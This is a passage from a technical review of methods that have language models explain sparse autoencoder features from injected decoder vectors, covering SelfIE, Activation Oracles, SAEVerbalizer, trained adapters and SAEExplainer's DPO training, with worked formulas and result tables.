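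The decoder direction leaves out part of what defines a feature. The encoder's weights and offset determine when the feature is active, but the explainer receives neither. Two features with the same decoder direction but different encoder offsets would get the same explanation, even if one activated on many more texts.

### Asking an untrained model

The first versions of this method involved no training. *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) used chat models' ability to summarise a passage in their prompt. It put a placeholder where the passage would be, followed by a request to repeat or summarise the message. As the model processed this prompt, SelfIE replaced the placeholder's activation at an early layer with a vector from another run of the same model. The model then wrote its summary as usual.

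The vector could come from a much later layer than the one that received it. Chen and colleagues suggest this works because all layers write to the same residual stream and so share a representation. In one test, they read the states of objects in a text-based game, such as whether a door was open, from the activations of Llama 2 70B. The method was right for 60% to 80% of the objects, about the same accuracy as a linear classifier trained on 100 examples.

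A language model also tends to continue a description beyond what the vector supports. A vector for Mount Everest might produce "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", although only the name came from the vector. Chen and colleagues therefore give each token $t_i$ of the answer a relevancy score,

$$P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}),$$

where $I$ is the prompt, $t_{<i}$ is the answer so far and $h$ is the injected vector. "Everest" scores high because the model would hardly ever write it without the vector. "Attraction" scores low because it is already likely after "popular tourist".

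*Patchscopes* (2024) describes a family of such methods by the prompt, position, model and layer that a vector comes from, and those that it goes to. Methods that train an explainer keep this setup but change how the vector is processed or modify the model.

### The injection scale

In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) applied the method to features of Gemma 2B. Their prompt asks for the meaning of the word "X", and they replace the activation on "X" with the feature's decoder direction multiplied by a scale. If the scale is too low, the model writes wrong explanations that contradict one another. If it is too high, the explanations become so generic that they would fit almost anything. The best scale varies between features. Wrong explanations are as fluent as right ones, so a reader can't tell from the wording that the scale was wrong.

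Kharlapenko and colleagues tested two measures, self-similarity and entropy, for finding a good scale. Self-similarity is the cosine similarity between the feature's direction and the activation at the end of the prompt, measured at layer 16. It is low when the model isn't using the vector, but it keeps rising with scale after the explanations become generic. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible first words of its answer, and it rises at high scales. A weighted difference of the two identified good scales more often than either did alone.

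They then generated 32 explanations per feature, at scales from 0 to 200, and had Llama 70B compare them with Neuronpedia's labels. Agreement was about 51%, or 54% when they used only the three explanations that the combined measure ranked highest. They checked 100 of the disagreements by hand, once with a forgiving standard and once with a strict one. Under the forgiving standard, the model's explanation alone was right for 33 features and Neuronpedia's label alone was right for nine. Under the strict standard, the figures were 20 and 21.

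The standard made such a difference because the model often described a word's meaning without giving the word. For a feature that activates mostly on "compile", the model explained what compiling is. For a feature that activates on words beginning with "Char", it wrote about gifts, apparently from "charity", and about charming things. A different prompt, which asks the model to repeat "X" four times, recovered some of these tokens. The comparison also favors the method because GPT-3.5 wrote Neuronpedia's labels for these features from only a few texts.

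### Norm-matched injection

Later methods set the size of the injected vector automatically. At the placeholder's position $p$, *Activation Oracles* uses

$$h'_p = h_p + \|h_p\| \cdot \frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

Here $h_p$ is the explainer's own activation at that position, $v$ is the feature's vector, and the double bars denote a vector's length. Dividing $v$ by its length keeps only its direction. Multiplying by $\|h_p\|$ then gives the added vector the same length as $h_p$. If $h_p$ has length 60, the added vector has length 60 whether $v$ has length 1 or 100.

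Chen and colleagues replaced the placeholder's activation, whereas this formula adds to it. *Activation Oracles* first tried replacement, but during training the activations at the placeholders grew to 20 times their normal length after the explainer's first layer and 100,000 times after its second. Adding a norm-matched vector instead fixed this. *Activation Oracles* injects the vector after the second layer, regardless of which layer it came from, and He and colleagues use the same set-up.

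Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, inject at the layer on which the SAE was trained, and include a strength $\alpha$:

$$h'_p = h_p + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

The injection covers the last four tokens of the prompt, and $\bar{n}$ is the average length of their activations. The default strength $\alpha$ is 0.2. If $v$ is at right angles to $h_p$, the cosine similarity between $v$ and the new activation is $\alpha/\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$. This is about 0.20 at the default strength, so the explainer has to detect a fairly small change of direction. At $\alpha = 1$, the similarity is about 0.71.

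Norm matching doesn't find the best scale for each feature. It provides a consistent scale, and training can then adapt the explainer to it.

### Choosing labels to learn from

Meng and colleagues trained their explainers on Neuronpedia labels for SAEs of Gemma 3, a family of open-weight Google models. Before training, they manually checked 200 random features from layer 31 of the 27-billion-parameter model. For 155 of these, the texts that activated the feature most strongly had no clear pattern in common. Of the remaining 45 features, 23 (11.5% of the sample) had an accurate label and 22 had an inaccurate one.

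Another language model, Qwen3-30B, filtered the labels in two stages. In the first, Qwen receives up to 12 activating texts with the strongest token marked and identifies which texts match the label. It then rates from 1 to 5 how consistent the marked tokens are and how specific the label is. To pass, a label needs at least 3 on both ratings and must match at least three quarters of the texts. The second stage uses stricter instructions on the first eight texts and requires at least 4 on both ratings and at least seven matches. A "gold" standard requires 5 on both ratings.

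Judging by the sizes of the training sets, fewer than a tenth of layer 31's 262,000 features passed the filter, compared with at least 19% of layer 16's. Meng and colleagues inspected 50 of the pairs that passed and found them generally sound.

Filtering also limits the results to features whose top texts form a clear pattern, because the test features must meet the same standards. The broad test set, GTS, contains 1,000 features that pass the training standard. The other two sets contain features that pass the gold standard. GG has 1,000 from the whole dictionary, and LIG has 200 with low index numbers. The SAE's training objective prioritizes low-index features, so they tend to represent more common and general patterns.

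### Training the layers above the injection

The explainer's prompt is the same for every feature. It announces an intervention in the model's hidden states and ends with "The target concept is:". The injected vector is the only information about the feature. If the label consists of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \text{prompt}, v).$$

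The sum covers only the label's tokens. Training the model to predict the prompt as well would teach it nothing about the feature, since the prompt never changes.

Meng and colleagues freeze the token embeddings and the layers up to and including the injection layer. Those layers process the prompt before the vector is injected, so they can't help interpret it. Changing them would also alter the space in which the decoder directions have meaning. Training updates the later layers and the final step that turns activations into words. The largest runs took about two hours on four A100 GPUs.

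Qwen3-30B judges whether an explanation matches the feature's label, answering yes or no. For an explainer built from the 27-billion-parameter model, with the feature's vector injected at layer 16, agreement rose with the number of training pairs as follows.

| Training pairs | Broad set (GTS) | Low-index gold (LIG) | Gold (GG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| 1,500 | 36.4% | 74.0% | 41.3% |
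| 12,000 | 48.1% | 80.5% | 49.2% |
| 48,000 | 52.3% | 80.5% | 56.1% |

The first 1,500 pairs account for more than two thirds of the total gain on the broad set. Training on 32 times as many adds only 16 percentage points, or about three points per doubling. An explainer can't learn what tens of thousands of features mean from 1,500 examples, so these pairs probably teach it mainly how to use the injected vector and what sort of answer to write. But the untrained result of 1.6% understates the model's ability, because it was measured with only one prompt and one injection strength, and Kharlapenko and colleagues had already shown how much an untrained model depends on the right strength.

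Qwen's standard for agreement is lenient. It is instructed to accept an explanation that is broader or narrower than the label, or that has a strong direct association with it. "The word 'stop'" would therefore count as agreeing with "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'", although only one of them predicts the feature's activations correctly. Agreement of 52.3% means that the explainer's explanations roughly matched the labels for about half of the features that passed the filter.

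### Layer, model size and injection strength

The next table gives agreement on the broad set for explainers trained on 12,000 pairs. The four columns are layers, from about a quarter of the way through each model to near the end, with the layer number in brackets.

| Model size | Early | Middle | Later | Near the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 19.6% (7) | 18.7% (13) | 8.9% (17) | 3.9% (22) |
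| 4 billion | 32.9% (9) | 29.4% (17) | 21.9% (22) | 11.2% (29) |
| 27 billion | 48.1% (16) | 39.4% (31) | 40.3% (40) | 24.5% (53) |

Larger models did better at every depth, and agreement generally fell towards the end of each model. One explanation is that a vector injected near the end passes through few layers before the model produces a word. Another is that late features differ from earlier ones. They may have more to do with the next word than with the text so far, in which case labels written from activating texts would fit them less well. Meng and colleagues inject each feature at its own layer, so their results can't separate these explanations.

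Injection strength hardly mattered above a low minimum. Agreement on the broad set was 18.9% at a strength of 0.01, 50.6% at 0.1 and 52.7% at 1. Changing the prompt's wording or the injection position also made little difference. Each variant was trained separately, so the results show that an explainer can learn to use almost any reasonable strength, but not how well an explainer trained at one strength would work at another. Meng and colleagues ran each configuration once, and sampling error alone is about 1.6 points with 1,000 features, so the small differences above 0.1 mean little.

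### A second dictionary, paired features and reversed features

Without further training, the same explainer also worked on a smaller SAE of the same layer, with 65,000 features. Agreement on the broad set was 64.4%, higher than for the SAE it was trained on, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because the test features differ. The explainer clearly hadn't just memorised one SAE's labels. A separate linear map also let it explain features from smaller Gemma models.

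Two SAEs trained on the same layer can contain very similar directions, though, so a new feature may be a near copy of one in the training set. Li and colleagues, who insert the vector at the explainer's embedding layer, tested how well they could label each new feature by copying the label of its nearest neighbour in the training data. The copied labels scored 58.5 out of 100 for similarity to the reference labels, compared with 40.1 for the best of five untrained explanations and 76.2 for the trained explainer. A lookup would therefore reproduce much of the trained explainer's performance, but not all of it.

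Meng and colleagues also injected two features at once, each at half strength. Features for exhaustion and deadlines gave "deadlines and exhaustion", features for river names and overflowing gave "river overflow", and features for love and coffee gave "love of coffee". The last two explanations name a relation between the concepts, which a list of stored labels wouldn't supply. But a language model given "river" and "overflowing" would readily produce "river overflow", so the relation may come from the model's general knowledge of what goes together.

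Injecting the negative of a feature's direction produced explanations with related meanings rather than opposite ones. A feature explained as "lessons learned" became "lesson plan", and one explained as "recent events" became "dates and years". Two lesson features with nearly perpendicular directions both changed to "lesson plan". Meng and colleagues interpret such cases as a sign that the explainer tracks how meaning varies with the sign of the direction. The examples are selected, however, and a simpler reading is that the topic survives the reversal and the explainer produces another common phrase about it. An SAE feature's activation is normally zero or positive, so a reversed explanation can't be checked against the feature's real behaviour.

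### Training an adapter for a frozen model

If 1,500 examples mainly teach a model how to use the vector, it may be unnecessary to change the model at all. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, tested this by freezing every weight and training only a small adapter, which transforms the vector before it enters the model. The simplest useful version is

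$$f(v) = \alpha v + b.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the scale, and the adapter adds the same vector $b$ to every feature's vector. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so its adapter has 4,097 trainable parameters. The adapter's output replaces the embedding of a placeholder in a prompt for an explanation of the feature. Training backpropagates the error on the label through the frozen model and updates only $\alpha$ and $b$.

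Pepper and colleagues compared adapters by their loss on held-out labels from Llama Scope. The last column shows this loss as the typical probability the model gives each correct label token.

| Adapter | Trainable numbers | Held-out loss | Probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.83 | 0.8% |
| Scale only | 1 | 4.54 | 1.1% |
| Scale and added vector | 4,097 | 1.79 | 17% |
| The same, plus a rank-64 matrix | 528,000 | 1.62 | 20% |
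| Full matrix and added vector | 16.8 million | 1.74 | 18% |

The added vector $b$ accounts for about 85% of the best adapter's improvement, even though it is identical for every feature and so can't contain anything about a particular one. When Pepper and colleagues gave the adapter a vector of zeros, the model wrote "references to specific locations and their characteristics", which reads like a typical SAE label. They also trained an adapter on labels in capital letters. All its explanations were in capitals at low scales, but almost none were at high scales. The explanation thus gets its form from the added vector and its subject from the feature's vector. Most of the drop in loss comes from learning the form, which is a reason not to treat the loss as a measure of accuracy.

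The full matrix fits its training labels much better than the rank-64 version, with a loss of 0.64, but does worse on new labels. It has 16.8 million trainable parameters, so it can memorise individual labels along with their mistakes.

### How the adapters compare with their training labels

For evaluation, the target model writes short conversations from each explanation. The hit rate is the percentage of these conversations that activate the feature, however weakly, so it is more lenient than generative accuracy. Each method supplies six candidate explanations per feature. Pepper and colleagues choose the best one in a first round of scoring, then score it again on new texts so that a lucky first round doesn't inflate the result. The table includes a second collection of SAEs, from the interpretability company Goodfire.

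| Candidates | Llama 8B, Llama Scope | Llama 8B, Goodfire | Llama 70B, Goodfire | Gemma 2 9B, Gemma Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six scales, no training | 30.1% | 36.4% | 48.1% | 28.5% |
| The training label six times | 36.6% | 50.8% | 50.0% | 32.6% |
| The label and five paraphrases | 41.1% | 56.1% | 60.4% | 39.1% |
| Six scales, trained adapter | 46.1% | 59.2% | 66.8% | 38.9% |

Pepper and colleagues emphasise the comparison with the label itself at 70 billion parameters, where a slightly larger adapter scored 69.7% and the label 50.0%. The paraphrases are the fairer comparison, because the selection step has no real choice among six copies of one label. The adapter leads the paraphrases by five points on Llama Scope, three on Goodfire's 8B features and six at 70B, but has no lead on Gemma. On detection scores, the adapter beats the paraphrases at 70B and at best equals the original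 labels on Llama Scope.

Because of the selection step, these explanations also don't come from the vector alone. The target model has to process test texts for all six candidates, although selecting by hit rate doesn't require searching a corpus for activating examples.

Trying six scales also produces both broad and narrow explanations. For one feature of the 70B model, a low scale gave "Technical code documentation and explanatory text", with a detection score of 0.86 and a hit rate of zero. A higher scale gave "A CMake variable that holds the path to a library or executable" (CMake is a tool for building software), with a detection score of zero and a hit rate of 100%. Among the features on which the two scores disagreed most, the explanation with the best hit rate usually came from the higher scale. Pepper and colleagues select separately for each score, so their best detection scores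 and best hit rates often belong to different explanations. The adapter may not have produced any single explanation that does well on both.

Freezing the model is useful because the model that explains the feature is then exactly the one that contains it, and the adapter is too simple to learn special rules for particular kinds of features. The adapter was slightly less accurate than low-rank changes to the model's weights, which Pepper and colleagues also trained. Its hit rate on Goodfire's 8B features was 59.2%, compared with 62.3% for the low-rank changes.

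### The Activation Oracles experiment

A side experiment in *Activation Oracles* gave a less favourable result. Training on roughly 45,000 filtered explanations helped, but the model still didn't surpass the GPT-5 mini baseline. The explanations were for features from three Qwen3-8B SAEs with 65,000 features each, and cost about $1,000 in API charges to produce.

The researchers also turned each explanation into four yes-or-no questions, such as whether a feature is related to stadiums, and trained the model to answer them from the vector. A third task was to write out the five texts that most activate a feature. Training on the SAE data modestly improved performance on some classification tasks and slightly reduced it on some auditing tasks, which involve finding out what a model has been trained to hide.

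The difference from Pepper and colleagues' results may come from the labels. The detection filter had already removed the worst explanations, so a trained model had fewer mistakes to improve on. Pepper and colleagues' labels included some very poor ones, and their adapters also had six attempts per feature.

### Can a vector explain more than the texts did?

Meng and colleagues call explanations based on example texts superficial, because such explanations describe what the texts have in common instead of what the feature represents. But they trained their explainer on labels that a language model wrote from the same kind of texts. Whether an explainer can improve on the labels it was trained on depends on the kind of mistake the labels contain.

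Training pushes the probability the explainer gives each label towards that label's frequency among features with similar vectors. Suppose 40% of the labels for one kind of feature are correct and the other 60% are wrong in many different ways. The correct label is still the most likely answer, so training can average out these random errors and make the explainer right more often than its training data. If the other 60% are all wrong in the same way, the explainer learns that systematic error as the most likely answer.

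There is good evidence that explainers do correct some random errors. One Goodfire feature shares the label "The assistant should complete a code snippet" with 50 other features, and for this feature that label has a hit rate of 2%. Pepper and colleagues' adapter described the feature as "Event listener and callback function definitions in code", which has a hit rate of 100%. Such complete reversals are rare. They found 30 among 4,541 Goodfire features and 87 among 3,243 from Llama Scope.

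Labels written from activating texts are systematically incomplete because they usually leave out a feature's effect on the output, which is arguably where a vector should help most. Training a model to reproduce these labels doesn't reward it for mentioning that effect. Meng and colleagues' filter makes this worse by removing features whose top texts form no pattern. Such a filter would remove the Pythia feature that promotes "she" and "her", even though its vector might reveal this effect when its top texts can't.

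Where Meng and colleagues' explainer improves on Neuronpedia, its explanations are, if anything, closer to the literal wording of the text. It replaces "lasting, enduring, eternal states" with "forever", and "describing bad or unpleasant things" with "nasty". In both cases the feature activates consistently on that one word, so the new explanation is better because it fits the activating texts more closely. Untrained models tended to do the opposite, describing what "compile" means without naming the word.

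A stronger test is to train an explainer without any labels written from activating texts. Pepper and colleagues did this with about 50,000 Wikipedia topics. They recorded the model's activation on a request such as "Tell me about factorials", subtracted the average over all topics, and trained an adapter to turn the difference into a description of the topic. On Llama Scope features, which were not in the adapter's training data, its hit rate was 39.3%, compared with 36.6% for the features' own labels and 41.1% for paraphrases. The decoder directions must therefore contain information that an explainer can use without learning to imitate text-based labels. But the result is fragile. The adapter's detection score was lower than the untrained model's, and on Gemma a similar adapter had a hit rate of 17.1%, against 28.5% without training.

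An explainer given a vector can also name information that is absent from the text, but it is hard to tell where that information comes from. Given "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", Llama answers "Athens" without mentioning Plato. For 91% of 500 such prompts, the Wikipedia-trained adapter named the unmentioned intermediate answer at least once, compared with 56% for the untrained method. There were 6,400 attempts per prompt, across all layers and many positions, and where both methods succeeded, only about 4% of the adapter's attempts contained the name. The target model may have represented Plato while working out the answer, or the explainer may have received a vector for *The Republic* and supplied the author from its own knowledge.

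Anthropic warns in its account of Activation Oracles that an explanation may reflect the explainer's understanding instead of the target model's, and at worst may be a plausible guess. A frozen explainer doesn't learn new ways to guess, but it can still guess from what it already knows.

Agreement with reference labels can't settle the question either, because an explanation that corrects a wrong label counts as a disagreement. Results from tests on activations are mixed. Li and colleagues' explainer scored slightly higher than its labels in simulation (45.1 against 43.3). But in He and colleagues' comparison, an Activation Oracles baseline had lower generative accuracy than Neuronpedia's default labels in all six layers tested.

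None of these explainers learned from the activations that its own explanations produced. The loss rewards matching the label's wording, so it doesn't distinguish a true alternative from a false one. For explanations of ordinary activations, *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) found that the gains in accuracy came from preference training rather than from fine-tuning on a model's selected outputs.

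## Rewarding explanations that activate the feature

In SAEExplainer, He and colleagues train an explainer using the activations that its own explanations produce. The explainer's only input about the feature is the feature's vector, which the researchers inject after the explainer's second layer. Another language model writes texts based on the explanation, and the target model's activations on those texts show how well they match the feature. Training then raises the probability of explanations that led to better matches relative to the others.

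### Warm-up, candidates and scores

The explainer starts as the instruction-tuned version of the target model, so its residual stream has the same number of dimensions as the vector. It first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's default labels for 10,000 to 40,000 features from a single layer. This supervised warm-up teaches it how to use the vector and what an explanation looks like.

The warmed-up explainer then writes six candidate explanations for each of 5,000 or 10,000 new features, with a high sampling temperature (0.9) so that they differ. From each candidate, a generator model writes four texts of 15 to 30 words. Its prompt asks for texts that express the explanation exactly, without drifting into neighbouring subjects, and that place it in a concrete situation instead of defining it. The candidate's score is the highest activation that any of the four texts reaches:

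$$s(e) = \max_{t \in \mathcal{T}_e} a_t.$$

Here $\mathcal{T}_e$ is the set of texts written from explanation $e$, and $a_t$ is the feature's activation on text $t$. The score doesn't use a reference label, so a candidate explanation can score higher than the kind of label the explainer learned from.

A single text can determine this score. In the earlier example, three in ten sentences written from "the word 'stop'" activated the feature, so the explanation's generative accuracy was 0.3. The chance that at least one of four such texts activates the feature is $1 - 0.7^4 = 0.76$. The broad explanation would therefore score roughly as high as the correct one about three times out of four.

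### From six scores to one pair

Suppose the six candidates for one feature score 20, 18, 12, 5, 0 and 0. The table adds invented activations for the individual texts.

| Candidate | Highest activation on each text | Score | Distance below the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 3, 0, 0 | 20 | 0% |
| B | 18, 17, 17, 16 | 18 | 10% |
| C | 12, 11, 4, 0 | 12 | 40% |
| D | 5, 1, 0, 0 | 5 | 75% |
| E | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 100% |
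| F | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 100% |

A feature enters the training data only if its scores meet two conditions:

$$\max_e s(e) \ge \tau_{\text{act}}, \qquad \frac{\max_e s(e) - \min_e s(e)}{\max_e s(e)} \ge 0.1.$$

The threshold $\tau_{\text{act}}$ removes features that no candidate activates strongly, since they have no good explanation to learn from. Activation scales differ between models, so He and colleagues set the threshold separately for each layer. It is 1 at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, 10 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and 100 at layer 22 of Gemma-2-27B. The condition on the right removes features whose candidates all did about equally well. With a threshold of 10, the feature in the table meets both conditions.

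Candidate A is the winner because it has the highest score, 20. The loser is the highest-scoring candidate that is at least 15% below the winner. B is only 10% below, so it doesn't qualify. C scores 12, which is 40% below A but higher than D, E and F, so C becomes the loser, which He and colleagues call a hard negative. The other four candidates go unused. If no candidate is at least 15% below the winner, the lowest-scoring one becomes the loser. That can happen only when the whole spread is between 10% and 15%, so these pairs have the smallest score differences.

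Suppose the feature in the invented example has a recorded maximum of 20, so a text's activation has to exceed 10 to count towards generative accuracy. A then scores 25%, B 100% and C 50%, so training would favour A, the worst of the three, over C and ignore B, the best. This is an extreme case, and over thousands of features, explanations with higher peaks probably also activate the feature more often. Still, averaging the four activations would use the same texts and depend less on one unusually high activation.

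### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the loss that turns such a pair into a change of weights. They start from a standard aim of reinforcement learning, which is to obtain a high reward $r$ without moving far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The model that does this best gives an answer $y$ to input $x$ the probability

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

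The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the reference model holds the trained one back, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Rafailov and colleagues then assume that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards, passed through the logistic function $\sigma$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers and cancels. For a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$, this leaves a loss that contains no separate reward model:

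$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

For the worked feature, $x$ is the prompt with the injected vector, $y_w$ is the explanation that scored 20, and $y_l$ is the one that scored 12. $\pi_\theta$ is the explainer in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the warmed-up explainer. The ratio $\rho(y)$ measures how much more likely training has made explanation $y$.

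At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are 0, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the difference of the logarithms is $\log 4 = 1.39$. Multiplying by He and colleagues' $\beta$ of 0.1 gives 0.139, and the loss falls to 0.626. For $\sigma$ to reach 0.9, the winner's probability would have to rise by a factor of about 3.5 billion relative to the loser's. A threefold change at each of 20 tokens is enough to do this, because the probability of an explanation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

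The gradient for one pair shows what each training step does:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big],$$

where $\hat r$ is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the corresponding ratio. Following it downhill makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely. The factor $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$ is a weight, which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the explainer learns to separate the pair. The activations themselves appear nowhere. They decide which explanation wins, but a pair scoring 20 and 12 starts with exactly the same weight as a pair scoring 20 and 0.

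He and colleagues then repeat the procedure with the improved explainer. It writes six new candidates per feature, the generator writes new texts, and a frozen copy of the improved explainer becomes the new reference model. They raise $\beta$ to 0.15 and lower the learning rate so that the second round makes smaller changes. Most runs reuse the features from the first round, so a feature that no candidate activated the first time can enter the training data if the improved explainer now writes one that does.

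### Near misses and zeros

Choosing a loser that scored 12 instead of one that scored zero assumes that the explainer learns more from near misses. The gradient gives two reasons to expect this. First, words that begin both explanations contribute equally to both log-probabilities and cancel. If the winner is "the word 'stop' after a negative" and the loser is "the word 'stop' in commands", the update only favors "after a negative" over "in commands". If the loser were "public transport", the update would also reward naming "stop" at all, which a warmed-up explainer may already do most of the time. Second, the weight on a pair shrinks quickly if the pair is easy to separate, so difficult pairs make up more of the later updates.

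An experiment in mathematics supports the idea. In *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, Lu, Zhu and Yu (2025) chose losing solutions that were nearly right. One correctly works out a discounted price of $10.80 but then subtracts the undiscounted $12 from the $20 paid. Across three 1.5-billion-parameter models and two tests, DPO with these losing solutions gave accuracies 1.6 to 3 points higher than DPO with random pairs. Lu and colleagues also gave more weight to pairs they judged more informative, so the choice of losing solutions may not explain the whole difference.

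Explanations with similar wording can still get very different scores, though. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, rate a pair of answers by dividing the gap in reward by the difference between the texts, measured by the number of token edits and the difference in the probabilities the reference model assigns to them. The average rating of a training set had a correlation of 0.59 with how much the trained model improved. Pairs therefore seem most useful for training when the answers are similar but one is much better.

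*Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that training works badly when the winner and loser in a pair have similar rewards. Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 answers per prompt and trained separate models on pairs from different points of the reward distribution. When the winner scored two standard deviations above the average, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a win rate of 34.6% on a test of instruction following if the loser scored one standard deviation above the average, and 48.2% if the loser scored two below. When few samples are available, they recommend using the lowest-scoring of five as the loser. The average score in the worked example is 9.2, so He and colleagues' rule picks a loser that scored above the average, while Xiao and colleagues' rule would probably pick one that scored zero.

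These results suggest that the loser should read like the winner but score far lower. Two explanations of one of He and colleagues' features, which activates on the HTML tags for superscript text, could form such a pair. After the first round, the explainer described the feature as HTML tags, specifically the opening tag for a table footnote, and none of the texts written from this explanation activated it strongly enough. After the second round, the explanation named the superscript tags, and all of the texts written from it activated the feature strongly enough. The two explanations would be close in wording but as far apart as possible in score. SAEExplainer's rule uses only scores, so it would choose the zero-scoring explanation as the loser only if no other candidate fell between zero and the 15% margin.

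Close scores are also more likely to be in the wrong order. Scoring on another four texts could easily reverse 20 and 12, but is less likely to reverse 20 and 0. Close wording carries a separate risk. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the winner and loser are too similar, DPO can make both less likely, because its training objective only requires the gap between them to grow. When the small model OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely. An explainer could likewise shift towards an explanation that is neither the winner nor the loser. SAEExplainer's scores rose during training, so a severe shift of this kind is unlikely.

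He and colleagues did not compare hard negatives with zeros or random losers, and the choice may matter little. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that performance barely changed when they varied the quality of the losing answers and kept the winning ones fixed, while better winners consistently improved it. If the same holds for SAEExplainer, most of its gain could come from the winners, and fine-tuning on them alone might recover much of it. But Zhao and colleagues found the opposite for explanations of ordinary activations, where the improvement came from preference training. Settling this for SAE features would require an experiment with the same winners and no losers.

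### Results on three target models

He et al. tested SAEExplainer on two layers of each target model, with 300 unseen features per layer. They compared its explanations with Neuronpedia's default labels and with labels that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for Neuronpedia. The table gives generative accuracy as a percentage.

| Target model | Layer | Default labels | GPT-5 | Claude | SAEExplainer |
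|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 20 | 21.0 | 38.9 | 40.0 | 46.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 31 | 27.8 | 49.3 | 49.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 33.9 | 54.5 | 55.7 | 58.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 27.9 | 46.7 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 10 | 37.6 | 35.3 | 44.4 | 53.6 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 22 | 16.2 | 18.6 | 18.8 | 26.6 |

SAEExplainer has the highest accuracy in every row, and Claude's labels come second. Its average lead is 5.6 points over Claude's labels and 21 points over the default ones. Its accuracy is still modest. Even at layer 15 of Llama, four in ten sentences written from its explanations failed to bring the feature's activation to half of its recorded maximum.

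The next table gives Gur-Arieh and colleagues' input and output scores, with the input score first.

| Target model | Layer | Default labels | GPT-5 | Claude | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 20 | 62.7 / 62.7 | 77.0 / 63.3 | 71.3 / 63.3 | 77.3 / 71.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 31 | 70.3 / 57.3 | 86.3 / 64.0 | 86.3 / 63.0 | 84.3 / 72.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 49.0 / 69.3 | 63.3 / 70.0 | 61.3 / 71.7 | 68.0 / 76.0 |
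| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 56.0 / 69.0 | 77.3 / 75.7 | 75.0 / 73.3 | 77.7 / 77.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 10 | 67.3 / 64.0 | 72.7 / 62.0 | 73.3 / 62.3 | 82.7 / 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 22 | 38.3 / 33.0 | 46.7 / 40.0 | 42.0 / 39.3 | 51.0 / 38.3 |

SAEExplainer loses to both GPT-5 and Claude by six features out of 300 on the input score at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. It also loses to both by at most five features on the output score at layer 22 of Gemma-2-27B, where no method scores far above the 33.3% expected from guessing. Two of its wins on the input score, at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and layer 25 of Llama, are by a single feature each.

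SAEExplainer has the largest discriminative gap in all six layers, but its texts that should *not* activate the feature did not always produce the lowest activations. They averaged 1.19 at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.99 for Claude's labels, and 0.09 at layer 25 of Llama, compared with 0.04 for GPT-5's. Both differences are tiny compared with the activations of 75 and 9 on the texts that should activate the feature.

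### How certain the lead is

He and colleagues tested statistical significance at layer 15 of Llama by resampling the 300 features 10,000 times. SAEExplainer's lead over the default labels was significant on all three scores, and was 24.5 points on generative accuracy (95% confidence interval 20.2 to 28.8). Its leads over GPT-5's labels were significant on generative accuracy (5.9 points, interval 2.2 to 9.7) and input score (4.7 points). Its 6-point lead on output score fell just short of significance (p = 0.058).

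The test left out Claude's labels, which scored higher than GPT-5's on generative accuracy at this layer, at 55.7% against SAEExplainer's 58.4%. If the uncertainty was about the same as for GPT-5, the interval for this 2.7-point lead would be about −1 to 6.5, which includes zero. However, SAEExplainer beat Claude's labels on generative accuracy in all six layers, which would be unlikely if the two were equally good. GPT-5's generative accuracy is also 52.5% in the test but 54.5% in the main results. With the higher figure, SAEExplainer's lead over GPT-5 would be 3.9 points and only just significant.

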